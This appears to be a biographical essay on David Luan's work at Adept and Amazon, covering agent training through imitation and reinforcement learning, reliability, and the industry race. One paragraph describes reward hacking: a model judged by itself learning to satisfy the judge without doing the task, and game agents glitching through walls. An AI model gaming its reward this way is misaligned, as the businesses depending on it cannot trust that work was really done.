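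Parmar's reason had more to do with Google. She told Kahn (2022), in *A wave of A.I. experts left Google, DeepMind, and Meta*, that AI research at Google was meant to improve existing products, not to create new kinds of product. At Adept, she said, "we can have both research and product together". Her complaint fits Luan's memory of using giant models at Google to replace older machine learning systems, but the explanation is hers, not his. She and Vaswani soon left Adept, in late 2022, to found another start-up, Essential AI.

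### The third period

In March 2024, Luan told Latent Space that AI research had moved from small groups of friends to large, focused projects, and that companies developing a product and its model together, using customer feedback, would come next. He called this "a big part of why I started Adept". According to the description of his Product-Led AI interview that month, he had come to see a product and a start-up as "a faster track to AGI", or artificial general intelligence.

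Luan uses "agent" to mean a system that takes a goal and correctly completes the steps needed to reach it. When an agent fails at a customer's task, he argued, a company that owns both the product and the model can turn the failure into a test and train the model until it passes. A pure research laboratory never sees the failure, and a company that rents someone else's model sees it but is less able to fix it. Luan predicted that companies owning both the product and the model would beat the large research laboratories, just as OpenAI had beaten Google.

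One weakness of the comparison is that Google would have had to take chips away from many of its researchers to copy OpenAI, whereas OpenAI only had to release a product to copy Adept. OpenAI had already released ChatGPT 16 months before Luan made the prediction.

Vaswani told Kahn in 2022 that Adept's software would learn from human feedback as well as from existing text, so Luan didn't invent the theory in 2024, though it may be partly hindsight.

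### From copying people to pursuing goals

Luan defines AGI as a model that can do anything a person can do on a computer. He dislikes definitions based on replacing people, including the one OpenAI used when he was there, outperforming humans at economically valuable work. In February 2025 he proposed an alternative test: whether the model can learn a new task as fast as a human generalist. By August he was describing a model that could *help* a person do anything they wanted on a computer.

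The definition is useful because it is easier to test than most, but it leaves open whether models will replace people. If a model can do everything an accountant does on a computer, the accountant's employer will decide whether to use it as a helper or a substitute, whatever Luan prefers.

His route to AGI starts with behavioural cloning, or learning by imitation. Luan told Latent Space that a Berkeley professor had argued to him years earlier that building AGI would take as much computation as evolution had used. Luan thought there was "a giant shortcut", because a model could copy what humans already know. Language models had taken the shortcut by imitating text. OpenAI's earlier game-playing systems had instead started from nothing and had to discover everything through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and gets a reward for success.

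Luan wants to use both methods, imitation first. They have different objectives:

Imitation: maximise log p(what the person did next | what came before)

Reinforcement learning: maximise the average reward over the model's own attempts

A model trained by imitation learns from examples of people, who mostly do sensible things. When it acts, its mistakes can lead to situations that aren't in the training data, such as a half-completed form with the wrong customer's name on it. Luan says early models were liable to "go off the rails" for this reason. With reinforcement learning, the model also practises in the situations its mistakes create. It can also be rewarded for a good solution that nobody has tried, whereas imitation rewards it only for matching the examples.

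This depends on judging correctly whether an attempt succeeded. A program can check a mathematical proof, but legal advice is harder to check. Luan proposes using the model itself as the judge, since he thinks models are better at recognising good work than at producing it. But the model could learn to satisfy the judge without doing the task. Luan recalls OpenAI's systems learning to finish simple video games by glitching through walls. He thinks this shows that AI can be original, but a company wouldn't want an agent to exploit similar flaws when handling its accounts.

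### How Adept was supposed to learn

Adept's first model, ACT-1, appeared in September 2022 and worked through a Chrome extension. As 4o4 AI summarises Adept's description, the extension gave the model a simplified rendering of the web page. The model clicked, typed or scrolled, then received the new page and acted again. In the best-known demonstration, it searched a property website for a house.

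When Adept launched, Greylock emphasised APIs, which let one program give instructions to another, and said the system would train on "every software tool and API out there". By 2024 Luan was calling APIs the easy part. He said almost no office job has an API for every step, so an agent has to use the screen as well. He compared this to building humanoid robots, which can work in rooms designed for people. Reading the screen also let Adept learn from recordings of people at work.

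This required a model that was good at reading screens. Most image models had been trained mainly on photographs, while Adept collected charts, tables, invoices and pictures of software. It published a small version of its model, Fuyu-8B, in October 2023, but had not trained that version on this collection. Fuyu-8B feeds pieces of an image straight into a standard decoder-only transformer, without a separate network to process the image first, so it can take images of different sizes without shrinking them.

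Luan put reliability ahead of autonomy. He said that many impressive demonstrations of agents worked about 60% of the time, which was no use to a business. One Adept customer's process ended with a real truck driving to a real place. Small errors add up quickly over a long task. If each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent and the agent can't recover from a mistake, then a task of 20 steps succeeds with probability p²⁰:

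| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 97.5% | 60% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.95% | 99% |

To turn a demonstration that works 60% of the time into a product that works 99% of the time, the developer has to make errors on each step about 50 times rarer. An agent that can notice and undo its mistakes doesn't need to be quite so accurate, which is one reason Luan cares about planning and backtracking.

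Until then, people would supervise. A worker could hand over several tasks at once, check the steps the agent had taken on any of them, and finish whatever it couldn't do. Luan said a failed agent usually stopped instead of giving a wrong answer. The workers' corrections would show Adept how skilled people solve the problems that its model could not. He said Adept wanted to assist people partly on principle, and partly because a company learns faster when it always works on tasks slightly too hard for its model.

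This is mostly a business case for human oversight, and it weakens as the agent improves and needs fewer corrections. Luan has said less about safety in general. At the Greylock event he said the field had "a lot, lot more to invest" in it, and warned that criminals could combine large code models with reinforcement learning to break into computer systems.

### Adept runs out of road

Adept raised about $420 million in total, including $350 million in its last round. In March 2024 Luan told Latent Space that the company was "completely sold out for Q1", meaning it couldn't take on more customers that quarter. Three months later, in a report on talks about a deal with Microsoft, Fortune (2024) wrote that Adept had struggled to win major customers. Both could be true if each new customer needed so much help from Adept's staff that a few were enough to fill its capacity. But Adept would then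 have been learning from only a few customers, and its whole plan depended on learning from them.

On 28 June 2024, Bloomberg's *Amazon Hires Top Executives From AI Startup Adept for AGI Team* reported that Luan and four other co-founders were joining Amazon, which would also license Adept's technology. DeepLearning.AI's *Amazon Onboards Adept* says that Amazon hired two thirds of the staff. About 20 people stayed under a new chief executive, according to AWSInsider's *Amazon Snags Top Execs from AGI Startup Adept* (2024).

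Luan said the remaining research needed more chips than Adept could afford, and TechCrunch reported that he did not want to turn Adept into a business that sold only small models. This is hard to reconcile with his argument, just three months before the move, that ever larger general models were becoming a commodity and that Adept was safer because it concentrated on agents. Adept was focused and had a clear goal, but in the end it too lacked critical mass.

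### Amazon

In December 2024 Luan and the Berkeley roboticist Pieter Abbeel started an AGI laboratory for Amazon in San Francisco, with Luan in charge. Its main product was Nova Act, a model and tools for building agents that work in a web browser. Amazon introduced it in March 2025 and made it generally available that December through AWS, its cloud computing business.

At Amazon, Luan had the computing power to try his recipe on a larger scale. He told Heath that his team was building a large set of "gyms", simulated versions of workplace software such as accounting programs, medical records systems and design tools. The model set itself a goal in a gym, attempted it, judged the result and received a reward if it had succeeded. Luan wanted agents that were 99% reliable at valuable office work. When he left Amazon, he said that Nova Act was at the top of the REALBench leaderboard for agents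 and had customers including Hertz and 1Password, though neither claim establishes how close it came to 99% reliability.

Luan announced his departure from Amazon on 24 February 2026, after less than two years there. He wrote that he could "take on more areas" at Amazon, but that with AGI so close he wanted to spend all his time "teaching AI systems brand new capabilities". According to CRN's *Amazon AI Lab Head, Nova Act Creator And Former OpenAI Exec Departs*, he described Nova Act as "the underdog" and said he was excited to "swing at the next idea". He doesn't seem to have announced what that idea is.

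He didn't complain about Amazon, but people rarely do in such posts. The company had reorganised while he was there. Rohit Prasad, who had run its AGI work, left at the end of 2025, and Peter DeSantis took over a larger group that also made chips. GeekWire found that three of the other four Adept co-founders had already gone. Erich Elsen left after four months, and Augustus Odena and Maxwell Nye, who wrote the scratchpad paper with Luan, left after about a year.

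In July 2026 Amazon cut jobs across its AGI organisation and closed the San Francisco site. The team had about 80 people at its peak. The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab* called this a retreat from a race that Amazon had never led. Amazon told GeekWire that its research on frontier models would continue under Abbeel, and that Nova Act would remain on sale. PCWPlus' *Bezárta alig másfél éves AGI-laborját az Amazon* reports that Amazon said it wanted to concentrate on the projects most valuable to customers.

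### Was he right about agents?

Luan recognized early that AI was heading toward agents. When he started Adept, few people outside the field had heard of them. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. OpenAI followed with Operator in January 2025, and Google with a Gemini model in October 2025. All three companies now sell agents and train them much as he proposed, with imitation first and then reinforcement learning.

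It seems less certain that he was right to emphasize the screen. Software development was the first kind of agent work to sell widely, and a coding agent can do most of its job by editing files and typing commands. The easiest large market for agents therefore didn't need the skill on which Adept had spent much of its effort. His argument could still hold for offices, where much of the software has no such text interface.

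His prediction about companies did worse, at least as he applied it to Adept. OpenAI and Anthropic began as research laboratories, but they built popular products and used them to improve their models, which is how he expected new companies to overtake them. They also had far more chips and customers than Adept. The prediction holds up well if it meant that companies would have to develop products and models together, but it has mostly failed so far if it meant that a new group of companies would overtake the existing laboratories.

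Start-ups can still do well from agents. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, was considering a funding round that would value it at $70 billion to $80 billion, up from $48 billion in September (Dina, 2026, *Cognition weighs new funding round at a $70bn to $80bn valuation*). A valuation measures what investors expect, but this one makes it hard to argue that Adept failed simply because it was a start-up. By February 2025, Luan had become unsure whether a new company like Adept could succeed, and he thought a start-up's best chance was to understand its customers better than the big laboratories did.

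He also wrote in his farewell post that Adept's technology and people "now drive computer-use efforts at every major lab". The known moves of its co-founders don't establish that. Elsen went to Databricks, Odena and Nye went to Meta, and Kelsey Szot was still at Amazon when Luan left. Other former employees may well have gone to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, but he didn't name them.
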